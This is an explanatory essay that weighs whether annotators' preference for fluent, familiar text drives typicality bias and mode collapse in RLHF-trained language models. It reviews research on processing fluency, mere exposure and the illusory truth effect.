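# Processing fluency, mere exposure and the preference for familiar text

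## The claim about familiar text and the notions it rests on

Processing fluency is how easily a person processes something, such as when reading print or following an argument. Psychologists have studied its influence on judgment for several decades, along with two related effects. People tend to like things more after encountering them repeatedly (the mere exposure effect), and they tend to rate repeated statements as truer than new ones (the illusory truth effect). Much of this work used faces, shapes, single words and short statements. More recently, AI researchers have used it to explain how people judge the answers of language models, the systems behind chatbots.

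For example, an annotator, a person paid to rate or compare a language model's responses, might see two answers to the question of why bread dough rises. One is that yeast eats the sugar in the dough and gives off gas, which the dough traps, making it swell. The other is that the swelling results from the retention, within the gluten matrix, of carbon dioxide evolved in the fermentation of sugars. Both are correct, and the annotator picks the one that reads more smoothly.

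That choice is not necessarily a bias. Someone who wants to know why dough rises is better off with an answer they can follow, so an annotator who rewards clarity is doing their job. The choice is biased only if the annotator mistakes ease of reading for some merit that the answer lacks.

Real annotation is much like this, but with longer texts. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had 300 people read a prompt and two responses, which together averaged about 356 words. The text was blurred, and participants uncovered it with the mouse as they read. They chose the more helpful response and then picked a reason from a short menu: more helpful, more accurate, more concise, less harmful, or other. The menu did not include "easier to read", so anyone swayed by ease of reading would have had to pick a different reason. Annotators also don't always choose the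 response that is easier to read. In one of the published examples, the annotator chose a rambling response about mayonnaise as a weapon over a plain suggestion of teriyaki marinade for beef patties.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues claim in *Verbalized Sampling* that ease and familiarity sway annotators in general. The paper came out in October 2025, and the machine learning conference ICML published it in 2026. Its thesis is that annotators "systematically favor familiar text" because of known psychological effects, a tendency the paper calls typicality bias. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that developers use people's choices between responses to train a reward model, a second model that scores responses by how much people would prefer them. The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards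 the kind that score well.

If annotators prefer typical text, the model will too. Zhang and colleagues use this to explain mode collapse, in which a model's output narrows to a few stock answers. In their example, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee tells the same one each time, about the coffee that got mugged.

They give the bias a precise form, which for any one prompt comes to this:

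R(y) = U(y) + α log P(y) + ε

Here R(y) is the reward that people's preferences imply for a response y, and U(y) is the response's real usefulness. P(y) is the probability that a base model, trained only to predict text, gives to the response given the prompt. The weight α sets how much that probability counts. The noise term ε depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when an annotator compares two responses to the same prompt. If the two are equally useful, their rewards differ only by α times the gap in log-probability. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula, converts that difference into the probability that an annotator chooses each response. With an α of 0.5 and a gap of 0.4, annotators would pick the more typical response 55 times in 100 instead of 50.

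Training can turn this weak lean into a strong one. According to the derivation in *Verbalized Sampling*, training raises the base model's probabilities for equally useful responses to the power 1 + α/β, where α is the strength of the lean and β is the strength of a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the base model. If a joke was twice as probable as another, it becomes four times as probable when α equals β, and 32 times as probable when α is four times β.

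A positive α in this equation means that people choose probable text, whatever their reason. Zhang and colleagues found a positive α in helpfulness ratings of 6,874 pairs of equally correct responses. They discuss the psychology in a single paragraph, which cites four ideas: mere exposure, processing fluency, the availability heuristic (judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind) and schema congruity (the idea that people accept information with less scrutiny when it fits what they already believe). These concern different outcomes (liking, estimated frequency, truth and acceptance), and an annotator's judgment of helpfulness is another. The body of the paper accordingly presents the step from these effects to annotators as a hypothesis, while the abstract more confidently presents the bias as a result of "well-established findings in cognitive psychology".

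### Processing fluency and its kinds

Whether the step holds depends partly on the kind of fluency involved. *Processing Fluency as the Source of Experiences at the Fringe of Consciousness* (Reber, Fazendeiro and Winkielman, 2002) defines perceptual fluency as the ease of identifying a thing's physical form, and conceptual fluency as the ease of grasping its meaning and relating it to what one knows. A faint photocopy of a nursery rhyme is perceptually hard but conceptually easy, while the reverse is true of a crisply printed page of Kant.

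The term "fluency" also covers both how quickly and accurately a person processes something, which researchers can measure, and the feeling of ease, which may be absent even when processing is fast. Winkielman, Jasko and Yoo (2025), in *Fluency shapes evaluations*, give the example of a badly worded recipe in a hard-to-read font, which is slow to decipher and feels like work. Recognising a familiar face is fast but may bring no feeling of ease. On their account, unfelt fluency can still affect a judgment, for instance by altering how a thing looks. In one study, people saw faces they had met repeatedly as happier than new ones. An annotator who sincerely denies noticing any difference in readability may therefore still have responded to one.

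Experimenters can change fluency by raising or lowering the contrast between a figure and its background, or by showing a prime, a stimulus that comes just before the target and prepares the mind for it. They can also use repetition, since people identify a briefly flashed word more easily if they have seen it before. Changing conceptual fluency requires manipulating meaning. Reber, Fazendeiro and Winkielman describe a study in which Winkielman and Fazendeiro showed a word before each picture. Participants liked the pictures best after a matching word ("dog" before a dog), less after a related word ("key" before a lock) and least after an unrelated one ("snow" before a desk). Schwarz et al. (2020) list the complexity and coherence of a message among the things that influence conceptual fluency, so a writer can change it through wording alone.

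For a long time psychologists treated these routes as interchangeable. An experiment by Reber and Wurtz gives this some support. Contrast affected how fast people detected a shape and symmetry affected how fast they told shapes apart, but both influenced a single overall rating of ease. *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye* (Vogel, Silva and colleagues, 2020) tested the assumption more directly. Its 264 online participants judged trivia statements for truth or for visual appeal. Some statements repeated the content of earlier ones in new words. For example, "The second of Gulliver's travels led to Brobdingnag" came back as a sentence about the second place Gulliver went to. The study also independently varied whether the print had high or low contrast. Repeated content did more to raise ratings of truth, and high contrast did more to raise ratings of visual appeal, so people seem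 able to distinguish the two kinds of ease at least partly.

The two responses an annotator compares on a screen normally share a font, size and background. Layout can differ, since models vary in their use of lists and line breaks, but most of the difference in how easy they are to process will come from wording, order and content. Helpfulness is also a judgment about content. Experiments on conceptual fluency therefore bear most directly on the claim, and results with pale print or blurred pictures transfer less well.

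### The model experiment

The study that set the pattern for the field used pictures and circles rather than text. Psychologists already suspected that mere exposure works through fluency, meaning that repetition makes a thing easier to process and this ease makes people like it more. If so, anything else that makes processing easier should also increase liking, even on a single viewing. Reber, Winkielman and Schwarz (1998) tested this prediction in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Affective Judgments*, which reports three experiments with a total of 109 participants.

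In the first experiment, participants saw slightly degraded pictures of everyday objects such as a desk, a bird or a plane. Before each picture, the experimenters flashed a contour of either the same object or a different one, too briefly for anyone to notice. Participants rated the pictures as prettier after a matching contour. *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure* (Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman, 2004) reports that a separate group, who pressed a key as soon as they recognised the object, were also faster after a matching contour, which shows that it made the pictures easier to process.

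In another experiment, people saw circles of varying contrast for one second each, and in the last, the researchers varied how long a shape stayed on the screen. They also varied the question in both experiments. Some people rated how pretty the circles were, and others rated how ugly they were. People rated the circles that were easier to see as prettier and less ugly. If ease had merely made every response more emphatic, they would have rated those circles as both prettier and uglier. Similarly, people liked shapes more and disliked them less when the shapes stayed on the screen longer.

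In 2001, Reber and Schwarz tested whether people simply like high contrast by showing them circles for 0.3, 1, 3 or 10 seconds. Contrast affected the ratings at short durations but not at 10 seconds, by which time even a pale circle is easy to see. The result supports the fluency account but also limits it, because the advantage disappeared once people had enough time to look. An annotator has far more than 10 seconds, but looking longer at a tangled sentence does not make it easy to read in the way it makes a pale circle easy to see, so the limit may not apply to text. The 1998 participants also rated only the looks of simple images, with nothing at stake and no content to assess. The experiments are good evidence that ease can raise liking, but they do not show whether it raises a considered opinion of an argument or an explanation.

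### Familiar, typical, predictable, clear and easy

Zhang and colleagues write that people prefer text that is "familiar, fluent, and predictable", and elsewhere they refer to typical and conventional text. These words do not mean the same thing. Text is familiar if the reader has met it, or something very like it, before. It is more typical the closer it is to the central case of its kind, as a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. It is predictable to the extent that the words so far allow a good guess at the next. It is clear if a competent reader can recover a definite meaning from it, whereas ease is a property of the reading and so differs from one reader to another.

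Legal prose can be familiar to readers and still hard for them to understand. Few people have read more contracts than lawyers, yet when Eric Martínez, Frank Mollica and Edward Gibson gave 105 US attorneys contract excerpts in legalese and in plain English, the attorneys found the legalese harder to grasp, according to Scientific American's *Even Lawyers Don't Understand Legalese, New Study Shows*. Another group of attorneys judged the plain versions to be of higher quality and no less enforceable. "No matter how we asked the questions, the lawyers overwhelmingly always wanted plain English," Gibson told MIT News. This partly supports and partly undercuts the claim about annotators, because the attorneys preferred the easier text to the more familiar style.

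Familiarity is also distinct from typicality. Someone who learned "'Twas brillig, and the slithy toves" at school finds it thoroughly familiar, though hardly any line of English verse is less typical. Something can also be typical but new. In work by Fazendeiro and Winkielman that Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman review, people studied random dot patterns that were all variations on one prototype, but did not see the prototype itself. Afterwards they preferred it to other new patterns and wrongly remembered having seen it. Typical things can thus feel familiar the first time people see them, which is probably part of why the two notions are so easily confused.

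A sentence can be clear and still surprising, as in "An octopus has three hearts." A passage can also be hard to understand even when its words are ordinary. In a classic study by Bransford and Johnson, people listened to a passage that described a household task without naming it. According to InThinking, a teaching site, 18 listeners learned beforehand that the topic was washing clothes, 17 learned it only afterwards, and 17 never learned it. Psychologists cite the passage as a standard case of conceptual difficulty, because its everyday vocabulary makes little sense without the topic but becomes easy to understand once the listener knows it.

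Predictability is the notion that AI researchers can compute, and they use it as a stand-in for typicality. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026), for instance, measures typicality as the average surprise per token (a word or piece of a word). Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the token. This measure can differ greatly from how easy a text is to read. One model in the study answered a story prompt with the single word "Silence". Scored without the prompt, that word came to 6.2 nats per token (a nat is the unit of surprise when the logarithm is natural), while whole stories by the same model averaged about 1.9 when scored with the prompt. No reader would find "Silence" three times as hard to read as a story. Nik Khah and Bahreini corrected the fault by always scoring a story together with its prompt. They also warn against treating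 either high or low predictability as a sign of quality, since the quality of generated text falls at both extremes.

What is typical by a model's measure also differs from what a reader finds typical. Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman distinguish averageness, which is a fact about a whole population of things, from prototypicality, which depends on the best example a particular person has in mind. They add that few studies have examined the two separately. A base model's probabilities reflect averageness across an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, while an annotator's sense of what is normal comes from one person's reading. A nurse and a programmer will find different answers typical, but the model assigns an answer the same probability whichever of them reads it.

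The word "fluency" adds to the confusion because it has another meaning in language technology, where it describes a property of the text. A text is fluent in that sense if it is grammatical and sounds natural, and people who evaluate machine translation often rate this separately from faithfulness to the original. A clause from a tax code may be fluent in this sense but hard to process, and therefore not fluent in the psychologist's sense.

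### How large an effect is

Ease can raise liking, and psychologists report the size of such effects in standard units so that they can compare studies that use different scales. The most common unit is d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures the spread of scores around their average. For example, readers might rate answers from 1 to 7, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and give plainly worded answers an average of 4.8 and tangled ones an average of 4.5. The difference is 0.3, so d is 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.2, which by convention counts as small. A related measure, g, includes a correction for small samples. Other studies report a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1. With two groups of equal size, a d of 0.2 corresponds to an r of about 0.10.

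If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means that a randomly drawn plain answer outscores a randomly drawn tangled one about 56 times in 100. Nobody watching a single annotator would notice. In a set of 6,874 independent pairs, however, the standard error of such a percentage (how much it typically varies by chance) is only about 0.6 points, so a 6-point preference for plain answers would be obvious. Equally weak preferences for longer answers or tidier layout would be just as obvious, and detecting a preference in the data does not establish its cause.

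### The claim as four premises

The psychological explanation of typicality bias is a chain, and it needs every link. Should one fail, annotators might still choose probable text, but for some other reason, for instance because probable text is on average more useful. The links are these:

1. **Typical text is easier to process.** "Typical" has to mean what the base model measures, so a response's probability must track the effort of the people who read it.

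2. **Ease raises judgments of quality.** Liking and belief are not enough, since annotators rate helpfulness. The rise must also go beyond what clarity deserves on its merits.

3. **It does so in careful side-by-side comparison.** The typical experiment asks for a quick rating of one simple item. Annotators have two long texts in front of them, and de Langis and colleagues found that in 54% of trials they went back to a part they had already left.

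4. **The effect is large enough to show in preference data.** It has to remain visible next to everything else that moves a choice, including accuracy, length, tone and the annotator's own opinions.

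## The mere exposure effect: liking what has been seen before

Mere exposure deals with familiarity more directly than the other three ideas that Zhang and colleagues cite. Zajonc (1968) introduced it in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* with a news story about a student who attended a speech class at Oregon State University inside a big black bag, with only bare feet showing. The professor said that over two months the other students went from hostility to curiosity and finally to friendship.

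"Mere" exposure means that a person can perceive the thing and nothing more. It excludes advertising that shows a product beside attractive people and most social contact, in which people also help and amuse each other. Someone who comes to like a chatbot's style because answers in that style have solved their problems has learned from reward, and the mere exposure effect need not be involved.

Zajonc began with correlations between how often people encounter things and how much they like them. In a standard count of printed English, "happiness" appeared 761 times and "unhappiness" 49 times. When 100 students picked the more favourable word in each of 154 pairs of opposites, most of them chose the more common word in 126 pairs. High-school students also tended to prefer the vegetables that farms produced in the largest quantities. Zajonc acknowledged that these correlations don't show whether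 exposure causes liking or liking causes exposure. People may like roses because they see so many, or they may grow so many because they like them.

Zajonc therefore ran experiments that controlled the exposure. In the first, 72 people saw supposedly Turkish words, such as "afworbu" and "lokanta", on cards for about two seconds each. The experimenter pronounced each word and the participant repeated it. For each person, two of the 12 words appeared 25 times, two 10 times, two 5 times, two twice, two once and two not at all. The experimenter then said that the words were adjectives and asked participants to guess, on a seven-point scale, how good or bad each word's meaning was. The words shown most often varied from person to person, so the result could not be due simply to some words sounding more pleasant. All 12 words got better ratings from the people who had seen them at least five times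 than from those who had seen them no more than twice. The odds of that happening by chance are 1 in 4,096.

Practice makes a strange word easier to say, which might have explained the result. Zajonc therefore repeated the experiment with made-up characters that looked Chinese, which participants could see but not pronounce, and 11 of the 12 were rated more favorably when shown more often. He then showed students yearbook photographs of men from another university and asked how much they might like each man. Nine of the 12 faces were rated more favorably when shown more often. Only this experiment asked about liking, since the other two asked people to guess a meaning.

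Zajonc suspected that new things make people slightly wary and that the wariness fades when nothing bad follows. As evidence, he measured how much seeing a word changed people's skin conductance, a sign of arousal. The response shrank over the first seven or eight showings and then levelled off. Many later researchers have preferred to explain the mere exposure effect through fluency.

### A curve that flattens

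Ratings in these experiments rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures. On such a curve, going from 1 to 10 exposures adds as much liking as going from 10 to 100. Zajonc used this to explain why Amster and Glasman had found no effect when they repeated ordinary English words up to 10 times. Their participants had already seen those words perhaps a thousand times, so a few more exposures should make little difference.

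Similarly, another hundred answers in a common style of writing should barely change how much annotators like it. The curve still allows a lasting difference between styles. If an annotator has seen one style 10,000 times and another 100 times, the gap on a logarithmic scale is the same as between 100 exposures and 1.

The logarithm in Zhang and colleagues' equation gives it a similar shape. The resemblance is suggestive at most, because a base model's probability for a response does not measure how often a given annotator has seen anything like it.

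### How large the effect is, and when it turns down

In 1989 Robert Bornstein pooled 208 experiments on mere exposure in a meta-analysis. The average effect was an r of 0.26, which corresponds to a d of about 0.54. With an effect of that size, a familiar item would score higher than an unfamiliar one about 65 times in 100. Bornstein found that the size of the effect varied with, among other things, the kind of item, its complexity, and the length and number of exposures. There was no significant effect when people saw one item over and over instead of several items mixed together.

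Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017), in *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect*, estimated 268 curves from 81 articles to track how liking changes with repeated exposure. They found an inverted U, in which liking rises and then falls. The curve appeared for all kinds of visual items but not for sounds. It appeared whether people saw items mixed or separately, when they rated the items after the whole series, and when each exposure lasted less than 10 seconds or more than a minute. Reading one short answer probably takes between 10 seconds and a minute, so it is hard to say whether the curve applies.

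If it does, that is a problem for typicality bias, because Zhang and colleagues' equation for it has no peak. Under an inverted U, the most familiar phrasing could be past its peak, and annotators would prefer something a little fresher. In experiments with pictures and invented words, the gain often begins to shrink after 10 to 20 presentations, but we can infer little from that about a style that a reader has met in thousands of different texts.

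### Conditions that strengthen or weaken it

Brief exposures tend to increase liking the most. Zajonc's participants saw each item for about two seconds, and Bornstein found larger effects for short presentations than for long ones. This may be because people still have something to gain from another look after a glimpse, but lose interest after a long look.

Boredom is the usual explanation for why liking eventually falls with repetition. In one set of four experiments, the pattern changed as the items became quicker to learn. With Zajonc's materials and procedures, liking rose with frequency. When the experimenters got participants to attend more closely, liking rose and then fell, and with simpler verbal items it fell from the start. Bornstein likewise found that repetition increased liking more for complex items than for simple ones. This suggests that readers would tire of a stock joke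 much sooner than of a general manner of writing, which appears with new content each time.

Repetition may also increase liking less for things that people dislike at first. When researchers repeatedly presented odours, neutral and mildly pleasant ones became more pleasant, but unpleasant and very pleasant ones did not change, the latter perhaps because they had little room to improve. *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure* (Mrkva and Van Boven, 2020) argues that repetition makes an item stand out from its neighbours, which increases liking but also makes feelings about the item more extreme. For a disliked item, these two effects work in opposite directions. However, an older experiment found that repetition could overcome a bad first impression as long as nothing unpleasant accompanied it. Still, an annotator who finds a chatbot's cheerfulness grating may not come to like it by seeing more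 of it.

In Bornstein's analysis, a delay between exposure and rating tends to increase the effect. This would make an influence on annotators more likely, since their contact with common styles goes back years. But laboratory delays are usually far shorter, so this is a long extrapolation.

Researchers disagree most about the role of recognition. In Bornstein's meta-analysis, exposure increased liking much more for items people had perceived without awareness than for items they had consciously seen. Bornstein later confirmed this in the laboratory with photographs and drawn figures, which gained more from exposures of 5 milliseconds than of 500. In *Subliminal Mere Exposure* (2000), Monahan, Murphy and Zajonc found that such flashes could also affect mood. People shown five items five times each reported feeling better than people shown 25 items once each.

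Other researchers have failed to reproduce the effect without recognition. Fox and Burns, in *The mere exposure effect for stimuli presented below recognition threshold*, ran three experiments and found no effect for items people did not recognise. Mrkva and Van Boven cite several later studies in which the effect was smaller or absent outside awareness.

The largest test, *Mere Exposure Effects on Implicit Stimulus Evaluation* by Van Dessel, Mertens and colleagues, had similar results. The researchers recruited 3,623 visitors to a research website for three experiments. Two used a pair of words that meant nothing to the participants, one of them Zajonc's "lokanta", and the third used invented food brands. Each item appeared for one second at a time, up to 12 times. People who could later say which item they had seen more often rated it higher, but the researchers found no significant gain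 among the rest. A direct comparison showed no clear difference between the groups, so the experiments do not establish that memory is necessary for the effect, but they make it doubtful that recognition cancels it. This matters for annotators, who often know that they have seen a style before.

### A failure with faces, and a very small effect

Jason Chow and colleagues at Vanderbilt University hoped to use mere exposure to help older people settle into care homes by showing them photographs of staff and fellow residents in advance. They first tested whether the effect worked for faces. Young (2022) described their *Psychology and Aging* paper for the British Psychological Society in *Study challenges idea that we prefer faces we've seen more often*.

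The team ran four similar experiments, each with 50 people aged 18 to 35 and 50 aged about 65 to 80. Participants saw 24 neutral faces, some more often than others, and identified the person's gender each time. After 5 to 10 minutes, they saw those faces and 24 new ones, and rated on a five-point scale how much they thought they would like each person. In every experiment, the team found "substantial evidence against a main effect of repetition on liking ratings". Leaving out participants who had done badly on the gender task did not change this result.

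Chow and colleagues point out that both age groups preferred the younger faces, a known result, so the ratings could detect a preference. However, a scale that detects a strong preference for youth could still miss a faint one for familiarity. They offer two explanations for the null result. One is the "decline effect", in which a finding weakens as researchers test it on more people and in more settings. The other is that people may be reluctant to say they like or dislike someone based on looks alone, whereas they would happily judge a song.

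The gender task may also have played a part. *Mental Rehearsal Increases Liking for Repeatedly Exposed Stimuli* reports six experiments in which repetition increased liking for letters, invented words and abstract images more when people also mentally rehearsed them. Sorting faces by gender keeps people attentive but gives them little reason to rehearse each face. No one seems to have tested this explanation.

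Van Dessel and colleagues, by contrast, did find that repetition raised liking, but only slightly. On a nine-point scale, people rated the more frequent word 0.13 points higher on average, and the more frequent brand 0.09 points higher. Divided by the standard deviation of those differences, the effects are 0.07 and 0.05. This measure is not quite the same as the d computed from Bornstein's average, but that doesn't explain so wide a gap between the results. Among people with accurate memory, the clearest result was a difference of 0.38 points between a word they had seen twice and one they had never seen.

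Together, these results suggest that a new experiment would find an effect smaller than 0.26, though even a very small effect could be detectable in a large enough set of preference data.

### What counts as the same thing in text

Annotators rarely read the same passage twice, but they repeatedly see the same ways of writing, such as an opening that restates the question or a closing offer of further help. Mere exposure can therefore affect their preferences only if liking spreads from passages they have read to new ones written in a similar way.

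Gordon and Holyoak (1983), in *Implicit Learning and Generalization of the "Mere Exposure" Effect*, tested whether liking spreads in this way. They used an artificial grammar, a set of rules that allows some sequences of letters and forbids others. In their grammar, XXRR was legal and XMRX was not. After seeing enough legal strings, people can tell new legal strings from illegal ones better than chance, often without being able to state a rule. Earlier work by Arthur Reber and Lewis indicated that they mostly learn which pairs of letters may occur and where.

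In one version of the experiment, 36 students looked at 16 legal strings, five times each. They then rated how much they liked 24 new strings, half of them legal, before hearing that any rules existed. On a seven-point scale, the legal strings averaged 4.29 and the illegal ones 3.89. In another version, 46 students memorised the strings and learned that there was a rule before giving their ratings, which averaged 4.52 for legal strings and 4.03 for illegal ones. A control group of 22 students, who had seen no strings beforehand, slightly preferred the illegal ones (3.67 against 3.54), a difference that could easily be chance. The students in the first two groups therefore preferred the legal strings because they had seen others built the same way, not because those strings were more attractive in themselves.

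Psychologists call this the structural mere exposure effect. Gordon and Holyoak found something similar with grids of 100 blue and orange squares. They made two random patterns and showed 20 people variants of each, with some squares switched to the other colour. Another 20 people saw the original patterns repeatedly. Both groups then rated new variants and the originals, and their liking fell steadily as more squares differed from the original. People who had seen only variants liked the originals as much as people who had seen them many times did.

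That is close to what typicality bias requires, since people preferred new items near the centre of a familiar category. But the effect was fragile. Gordon and Holyoak found no effect in a preliminary study with only one original pattern, and their pilot work showed that the spread of liking to new items disappeared when people had to rate many more than 10 grids. This limit may matter for annotators, who may judge dozens of responses in a sitting.

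Later researchers found further limits. In three experiments with artificial grammars, people slightly preferred new strings that followed the rules, but only when the test closely matched the training. The preference vanished when the experimenters changed the symbols but kept the rules, and when people memorised fragments and then rated whole strings. In all these cases, people could still tell which strings followed the rules. Their liking, unlike their knowledge of the rules, seems to have depended on surface features. If the same holds for prose, a preference for familiar text would depend more on recurring words and layouts than on the kind of reasoning in an answer.

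The familiarity of the symbols also matters. In another series of four experiments, people came to prefer new rule-following strings when the symbols were highly familiar. With moderately familiar symbols, they preferred only the exact strings they had seen, and with very unfamiliar symbols, they showed neither preference. The symbols of written English are extremely familiar to its readers, so on this point the evidence favours an effect for text.

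An experiment with music suggests that people may not be able to identify what they have come to like. Participants heard tunes in which one part mirrored another according to a rule. Afterwards, how much they liked new tunes depended on whether the tunes followed the rule, but they could not reliably tell which tunes did. Annotators could likewise be unable to identify the features of style they have come to like.

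Studies of sentences come closer to ordinary reading. Luka and Barsalou (1998), in *The Role of Sentence Priming on the Implicit Memory of Syntactic Structures*, studied whether people carry a memory of grammatical structure from one sentence to another. Linguists also study why odd sentences sound better after repetition. Brown, Fanselow and colleagues, in *Middle ratings rise regardless of grammatical construction*, found that the ratings of middling sentences rose over repeated exposure, whatever their construction. This looks more like increasing leniency towards borderline sentences in general than a growing preference for one familiar form. In another set of experiments, on questions in English and German, ratings of odd sentences rose and then levelled off short of full acceptability.

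These studies used single sentences and mostly measured whether people found them acceptable, which is quite different from whether people find an answer helpful. No published experiment seems to have exposed readers to a prose style, or to AI-written text, across different passages and then measured how much they liked new text of the same kind. In a simple experiment, one group could spend some weeks reading answers in one style while another group read the same content in a different style. Both groups would then choose between new answers that said the same thing in each style. If each group preferred the style it had been reading, familiarity would be the likely cause, because any advantage in clarity would be the same for both groups.

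## The illusory truth effect: believing what has been repeated

Annotators judge accuracy as well as how much they like an answer. In the study by de Langis and colleagues, they could give "more accurate" as the reason for a choice. An annotator who can't check a claim has to go by how true it seems, and repetition affects that impression. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) suggest that some false beliefs persist partly because people keep hearing them. They cite a survey in which nearly half of the teachers questioned in Great Britain and the Netherlands believed that people use only ten percent of their brains. An annotator who has often heard this myth may find an answer that repeats it more accurate than one that corrects it.

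Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino first reported the effect in 1977. Their participants rated the truth of plausible statements in three sessions. Some statements were true, such as "Lithium is the lightest of all metals", and some were false, such as one that called the capybara the largest marsupial. In the second and third sessions, half the statements were repeated and half were new. Ratings of the repeated statements rose from session to session, equally for true and false ones.

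*The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021) describes the two phases of most later experiments. In the exposure phase, participants read a set of statements, often while rating how interesting each one is or sorting them by topic. In the test phase, which follows immediately or up to several weeks later, they rate the truth of those statements mixed with new ones. The effect is the difference between the average ratings of the repeated and new statements. Researchers usually choose statements that few people would know to be true or false, such as one about the length of a giraffe's pregnancy. Henderson and colleagues analysed ratings from 567 people, who gave repeated statements an average of 4.52 on a seven-point scale and new ones 4.14.

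### The average effect and its spread

The largest synthesis, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026), combines 366 effect sizes from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. The estimated average effect is g = 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). At that size, a repeated statement would be rated truer than a new one about 60 times in 100.

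Ye and colleagues corrected this estimate for small-study effects. Small studies with null or negative results were scarcer than expected, which suggests that some researchers never published theirs. An earlier review had also found that 96% of studies of the illusory truth effect reported statistically significant results. Ye and colleagues therefore modelled how effect size varied with precision and estimated what a perfectly precise study would find, which lowered the average. They caution that this method is less accurate when studies differ as much as these do.

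The average effect size is somewhat uncertain because calculating it requires the correlation between people's ratings of repeated and new statements, which no article gave in its text. The team computed this correlation from raw data where they could and used a typical value for the other 282 effect sizes. Using the lowest and highest plausible values instead gave averages between 0.35 and 0.44, so the conclusion doesn't depend much on the value chosen.

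In 2010, Alice Dechêne and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 51 studies. The effect size (d) was about 0.5 when repeated statements were compared with new ones, and 0.39 when the same statements were compared before and after repetition. Ye and colleagues included only comparisons between repeated and new statements, so their estimate of 0.37 should be compared with the earlier 0.5. The correction for small studies probably explains at least part of the difference.

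The effect also varies widely. The variances that Ye and colleagues report imply that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.45. If these effects follow a bell curve, about a fifth are below zero, meaning that repetition made statements seem less true. Some of the spread may come from how the calculation standardises different rating scales, but much of it reflects real differences between experiments.

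The effect also varies between people. *The truth revisited* (Schnuerch, Nadarevic and Rouder, 2020) examined eight data sets with 1,105 people and 38,904 judgments. The great majority rated repeated statements as truer, but in five of the eight sets a minority reliably rated them as less true. A pool of annotators could therefore include some who distrust familiar statements, and the pooled data would show only the net effect.

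### What makes the effect larger or smaller

Ye and colleagues compared experiments that differed in their tasks, materials and timing. The table gives the average effect under the main conditions, without adjusting for other differences between the experiments.

| Condition | g | 95% confidence interval | Effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Task at first exposure** | | | |
| Judging truth | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 | 78 |
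| An unrelated task | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 | 213 |
| Only reading or listening | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 | 73 |
| **Cue at first exposure** | | | |
| Statement is false | −0.18 | −0.33 to −0.03 | 40 |
| No cue | 0.43 | 0.36 to 0.50 | 287 |
| Statement is true | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.88 | 33 |
| **Material** | | | |
| Trivia and similar statements | 0.41 | 0.33 to 0.48 | 309 |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.34 | 43 |
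| Opinions and marketing claims | 0.47 | 0.20 to 0.73 | 12 |
| **Wording of the repetition** | | | |
| Verbatim | 0.36 | 0.29 to 0.44 | 350 |
| Same gist in other words | 0.63 | 0.35 to 0.91 | 16 |
| **Delay before the test** | | | |
| None | 0.46 | 0.35 to 0.56 | 135 |
| Within a day | 0.33 | 0.23 to 0.43 | 138 |
| Up to a week | 0.36 | 0.21 to 0.50 | 47 |
| More than a week | 0.25 | 0.06 to 0.44 | 41 |
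| **Time per statement at test** | | | |
| 5 seconds or less | 0.42 | 0.19 to 0.64 | 29 |
| More than 5 seconds | 0.27 | −0.02 to 0.56 | 19 |
| Participant's own pace | 0.37 | 0.30 to 0.45 | 314 |

Repeating a statement has little effect on belief if people judge its truth when they first encounter it. After adjustment for the other conditions, the effect is 0.32 smaller than after an unrelated task and 0.46 smaller than after passive reading. Judging truth may protect people by bringing relevant knowledge to mind, though the protection seems to fade after about two days. Participants in the 1977 study judged truth from the start, so the effect first appeared under a condition that now seems to weaken it.

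The protective effect of an early truth judgment is unlikely to help annotators much. They first met most familiar claims in conversation or ordinary reading, where few people stop to ask whether each sentence is true. The accuracy judgments they make while annotating come later and correspond to the test phase.

Telling people that a statement is false when they first see it can reverse the effect, so that they later rate it as less true than a new one. The form of the cue seems to matter, although each estimate rests on few effect sizes. Compared with no cue, feedback after the whole exposure phase lowered the effect by 1.12 (seven effect sizes), immediate feedback by 0.91 (two), marking the source as unreliable by 0.73 (16), and qualifiers such as "it is unlikely that" by 0.57 (seven). Labels, such as a note that fact-checkers dispute the claim, made no reliable difference, but that result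 rests on only five effect sizes. Cues that a statement is true seemed to strengthen the effect, but this result did not hold with every method of filling in the missing data.

Headlines produced a smaller effect than trivia. Researchers often take headlines from real or fake news without checking that people find them equally believable, and the look of a social media post may also make readers wary. If annotators are similarly wary of a chatbot's answers, the effect for headlines may predict their behaviour better than the overall average.

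Paraphrases, which repeat only the gist of a claim, produced an effect at least as large as verbatim repetition did, and the difference was not significant. Only 16 effect sizes were for paraphrases, so the safest reading is that the effect does not require identical wording. This makes it more relevant to annotators than an effect limited to exact repetition, because two texts seldom make a claim in the same words.

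The evidence on delay is harder to interpret, because experiments with different delays often used different tasks. The 2010 meta-analysis found no relation between delay and effect size. After adjustment, Ye and colleagues found a smaller effect for tests later the same day than for tests later the same week, and no other significant difference. Earlier studies that varied the delay directly also disagreed. One found no effect after ten minutes but a clear one after a week, while another found a larger effect after a few minutes than after a week.

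Henderson and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses and analysis, then gave the same people the same task immediately, a day later, a week later and a month later. The effect appeared at all four delays but shrank as the delay grew. This is better evidence than a comparison across unrelated experiments, and it suggests that one encounter with a claim has a limited influence months later. However, an annotator will have met common claims many times, some of them recently.

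The time allowed at test made no reliable difference to the effect. This is weak evidence that the effect survives slower judgment, because few experiments set a time limit and Ye and colleagues give inconsistent counts (19 effect sizes for more than five seconds in one part of the paper, 54 in another). Warnings that some statements were false also made no significant difference, whether they came before exposure or before the test.

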